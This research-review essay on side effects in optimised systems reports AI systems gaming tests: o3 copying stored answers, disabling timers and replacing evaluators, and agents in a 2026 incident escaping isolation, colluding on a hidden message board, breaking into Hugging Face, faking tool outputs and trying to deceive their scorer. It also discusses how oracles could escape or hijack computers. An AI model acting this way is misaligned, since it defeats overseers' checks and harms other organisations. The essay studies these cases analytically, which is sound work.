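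Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is one response to the problem of self-fulfilling predictions. It predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. The operators hide a small random share of its answers until the predicted events have or haven't happened, and they update the model only on those. Training therefore doesn't reward the oracle for choosing predictions that people will make come true.

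This design restricts the oracle's answer but not how the oracle reaches it. SilentCal (2018), in *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, notes that the design doesn't address side-channel attacks. The oracle might take over other computers to calculate a better answer. A counterfactual version of D would give the same remainders as before, since they are correct whether or not anyone reads them, and it could still falsify the log.

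SilentCal suggests an oracle that is certain its actions have no effect on the world or on its own internal state. This is rather like making Model N a permanent belief. Suppose the oracle accidentally hijacks computers around the world, and they finish a long calculation and send it the result. The oracle would have to conclude that it got the right answer for some other reason, so it wouldn't learn to hijack computers again.

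The oracle might still infer that the world contains an AI just like itself, work out how that AI could escape, and do the same things to cooperate with it. SilentCal, who describes the whole proposal as "Likely wrong, but I don't know how," replies that an oracle which considers only what its own actions cause would have no reason to do this. A more serious limitation is that the proposal doesn't work for systems that try things at random and repeat whatever succeeds, because such a system can learn to use a side effect without having any belief about it.

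Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores any relation between its prediction and the world it is predicting. A counterfactual oracle may not be consequence-blind. For example, someone asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman knows the question is about a fictional world, but may still choose an answer to impress their friends. Rubi and Johannes conclude that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that they are consequence-blind.

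Counterfactual oracles can also make self-fulfilling predictions when there are several of them. Rubi and Johannes imagine that two companies each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. To put numbers on this, suppose that the price will be 50 if nobody publishes a forecast, and otherwise 50 plus half the average published forecast. Each oracle ignores its own forecast but expects people to read the other's. If the forecasts are p₁ and p₂, then

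p₁ = 50 + p₂/2 and p₂ = 50 + p₁/2.

The only solution is for both forecasts to be 100. Once the companies publish them, the price becomes 100, twice what it would have been without the oracles.

Rubi and Johannes define consequence-blindness in terms of the oracle's prediction, so an oracle could ignore what people will do with its answer and still know that the steps it runs can free up memory on the host. They would prefer an oracle that doesn't know it exists, which should also rule out planned side effects. But this knowledge is hard to remove reliably, because a model might infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

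Rubi and Johannes don't know of any training process that makes a consequence-blind oracle more likely. Historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction changed the outcome, so an oracle that takes its influence into account can get the same training score as one that ignores it.

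## Recorded cases of optimised systems using side effects

Most of the predictors and oracles in these arguments are hypothetical. But engineers have optimised real systems that reached high scores in ways nobody intended, and have then examined how the systems did it. The oldest cases below come from electronics.

### Circuits that used the physics of the chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an evolutionary algorithm that designed a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The algorithm configured 100 cells of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by changing the contents of a memory. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and where its signals went. The intended output was the voltage on one pin, which was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for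 the other.

The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst to get a reading. The score was

fitness = (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|.

Strings with better scores had more descendants, each with a few random changes. The constants k₁ and k₂ corrected for a flaw in the measuring equipment, whose readings for the two tones differed by about 0.7% even when a circuit only copied its input to its output. Without the correction, these useless circuits scored above zero, and evolution got stuck on them.

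After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly. Many people had thought this impossible, because the circuit had no clock or other timing component. Each cell responds in less than 5 billionths of a second, and one cycle of even the faster tone lasts more than 20,000 times as long.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of them, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Holding one of these cells constant still severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggests that such cells may have influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Someone who treated the wiring diagram as a complete description would have removed them, just as someone who trusted JAX's record of a function would have thought that its list never changed.

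Even the circuit's input-output function depended on the physical chip as well as on the 1,800 bits loaded into it. When Thompson loaded the same bits into another part of the chip, the score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit worked across the 10 °C range of temperatures it had been exposed to during evolution, but its output became unsteady when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43 °C.

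Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. The algorithm could connect ten transistors through programmable switches, and the target frequency was 25 kHz. The score was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

if the frequency f was above 60 Hz, and otherwise just a. Here a is the strength of the output signal, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. The first term rewarded any strong signal, even noise, because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate and evolution needed something to start from.

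Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some circuits scored highly without being stable oscillators. They used the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. A signal that arrives at exactly 25 kHz and stays steady for 2 milliseconds scores a + k × f_target, whether the circuit generates it or only relays it.

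Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. Some stopped oscillating when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged. In earlier experiments, some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them, because current flowed through it.

The radio signal was an unintended input rather than a side effect, because the circuit didn't produce it. Thompson's unconnected cells are closer to a side effect, because they changed the electrical conditions around them by a route that wasn't in the wiring diagram, and the change eventually affected the output.

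Neither circuit had a model of the world, so neither could have planned to use these routes or to mislead anyone. They resemble the version of program D that calculates nothing about the operator and has its log-writing steps only because selection favoured them. The two cases are therefore evidence about selection rather than deception. They also provide little evidence about Byrnes's argument that backpropagation gives some protection against hardware exploits, because both algorithms tried circuits on real hardware and kept those that scored well.

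### Code that exploited the scoring software

Software can also get a high score in unintended ways, such as by using data left in memory or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The Japanese company Sakana AI built the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the system translated existing machine-learning code into kernels, evolved them by keeping and combining the best, and stored useful ones in an archive. The kernels were meant to produce correct numerical results as fast as possible. Sakana claimed that they ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than the original code.

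Outside analysts couldn't reproduce these gains. In February 2025, Sakana admitted that some kernels had avoided the correctness check through what it called "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The company had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier run of the original code.

A test of the remainder programs could have a similar flaw. Suppose the testing software computes the right answer, leaves it in memory, and then runs the program. A program that copies that answer from memory will pass every test quickly, without reading its input. Outside the test, it will return whatever is in memory. Its extended function shows the fault, because its output depends on the host state and not on the input.

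Halfacree's account contains no evidence that the system acted for a reason. Sakana described it as finding ways to "trick" the evaluation, but selection for speed would favour such kernels whether or not the language model that wrote them understood why they were fast.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides better evidence about reasons. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, uses "reward hacking" to mean any way a model cheats on a task to get a high score. Most of its examples involve OpenAI's o3 model.

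In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, and the scoring program compared the kernel's result with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3 wrote code that found this answer inside the running scoring program and returned it. The code also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics chip to finish, so the recorded time was close to zero. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that its answer would match anything. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success.

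The false running time is much like D's false log entry, since in both cases a record that people rely on becomes false when the program runs. But o3 explained what it was doing in comments in the code, so only someone who looked at the score without reading the code would be misled.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on another set, RE-Bench, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run.

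o3 often seemed to know that its methods were unwanted. After it had planned to copy the stored answer, METR asked ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did fit. As Shkolnikov warns, a later answer doesn't by itself show what a model believed earlier. But METR also had some evidence from the time of the decisions. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 past queries, and the flagged examples that METR read contained explicit reasoning about reward hacking.

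METR also added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the result to fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

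One run changes a figure by 5 percentage points, so these differences are too small to show which instruction works best. But if o3 had cheated only because it misunderstood the task, a plain instruction not to cheat should have reduced the cheating more. METR admits that the Alzheimer's story was contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero also describes, tests motives more directly. The researchers trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading algorithm preferred, then looked at cases where these preferences conflicted. o3 strongly favoured the grading algorithm's preferences, and increasingly so as training progressed. As in Shkolnikov's test with Amy, the evidence comes from changing beliefs and observing whether behaviour follows.

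Rogero's review includes several measurements from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its task attempts in an early version of a test called MirrorCode. It tried to get the grading rubric from the testing software. The software company Cursor used another model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

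These two figures measure slightly different things. Replacing an evaluator changes the host, but looking up an already public answer may not, so much of what people call reward hacking involves no side effect worth counting. A study that reports one combined rate for both won't show how often models use side effects.

It is also unclear whether more capable models reward hack more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models, and *ImpossibleBench* found the same except for Claude models. *SpecBench* found that more capable models reward hack less. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers thousands of attempts by three frontier models to speed up kernels and improve algorithms. It evaluates the code on a separate set of realistic tasks, which can reveal when a higher score isn't a real improvement.

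### Commands with effects beyond the task

An agent with access to tools writes commands that other software carries out. The commands go through the intended output channel, but their effects can reach far beyond the task.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in internal cybersecurity tests got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released.

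ExploitGym tests whether an agent can find and exploit a security flaw in a program. To prove that it has succeeded, the agent submits a "flag", a piece of data it is supposed to obtain by exploiting the flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the scorer received only what they submitted.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, found in the agents' transcripts. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

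Within four hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them cheat on the whole test. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject a flag if it detected cheating, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. They altered the programs they were supposed to exploit, and tried to manipulate the scorer and falsify the records of their own actions.

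The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted login details or computing infrastructure that the group could share. OpenAI adds in its technical report on the incident that the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the evaluator. Fortune (2026) had given a simpler account in July, before the investigators read the agents' reasoning. It reported that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not even have thought of this as cheating.

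The agents' actions fit these stated reasons. Some agreed to end their own runs early so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. An agent trying only to solve its own task would have had little reason to do this, though one that thought it was already disqualified would have lost little by stopping.

The agents nearly always targeted the automated scorer. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that one of the most serious examples was a malicious code change submitted with a misleading description. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

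Agents deliberately faked tool outputs in more than 96 of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators saw were obvious tests of the method. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use different records from the ones the investigators read.

Whether the agents deceived the scorer depends on the definition of deception. Under Ward's test, the scorer counts as believing that a flag is legitimate only if it would act differently on learning that the agent had cheated. The agents thought it would, but they were wrong, so the scorer had no such belief and they couldn't deceive it. Under a definition that includes failed attempts, they did deceive it, and their reasoning makes the attempt unusually easy to establish.

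OpenAI's report also gives evidence of how the behaviour developed. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own results with those of a hidden original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another task, an agent had to publish a web post showing a specified update time, but the website offered no way to set that time. The agent gained more control over its machine than the task allowed and used that control to change the time on the post. Here the reward depended directly on an altered record, whereas D's log entry doesn't affect its score.

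Tasks that agents can't solve as intended seem to encourage this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

People outside OpenAI can draw only limited conclusions. According to the METR report, which beSpacific (2026) republished, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on a single week of activity. OpenAI reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the software and instructions of its public products. The agents' behaviour in the test is therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see anything similar.

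### Whether an input-output definition would notice

o3's code and the July agents' commands are text that the models produced. Any two models with the same input-output function would write the same code and commands in the same situations, so a definition based on that function can count these cases. In this respect they are like program B, whose fault is in its answers, and unlike D, whose answers are all correct.

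To judge the text, though, someone has to know what it does. A command that breaks into one computer may do nothing on another where engineers have fixed the flaw. The extended function includes this difference if the host state covers every machine the command can reach. Evaluators still need a rule for which changes matter, but almost any rule would count a replaced evaluator or a break-in at another company.

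In Sakana's case, whether side effects matter depends on whether the language model or the kernel it wrote is being judged. The kernel is an ordinary output of the model, which evaluators can read and test. But when the kernel runs, data left in memory is a hidden input, so its answers in one test may not show what it will return elsewhere. Testing the output pin of Thompson's circuit showed that the circuit gave the right answers, but not how it did so or that it might stop working in another part of the chip.

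No trained neural network in these cases exploited its hardware through its own calculations, without using tools or writing code for another program to run. None of them is therefore a precedent for the RowHammer attack on a model's own training score. Thompson's circuit comes closest, but his algorithm could connect logic gates in ways that digital designers have to avoid. Training a neural network normally changes only the numbers in a fixed program on a conventional chip, which probably leaves much less freedom to exploit the hardware's physics.

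Models that only predict can still use unintended information in their inputs. Rogero cites a study by Zech and colleagues of models trained to detect pneumonia from chest scans. The models partly relied on recognising which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. But the clue was in the image, so the models didn't have to affect anything to use it.

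The rounding differences that Yuan and colleagues measured show that hardware can change a model's answers, but not that a network exploits its hardware. To show that, researchers would need evidence that training favoured certain parameters because of their physical effects. They could begin as Thompson did, by moving the finished system to different hardware and checking whether its advantage disappears.
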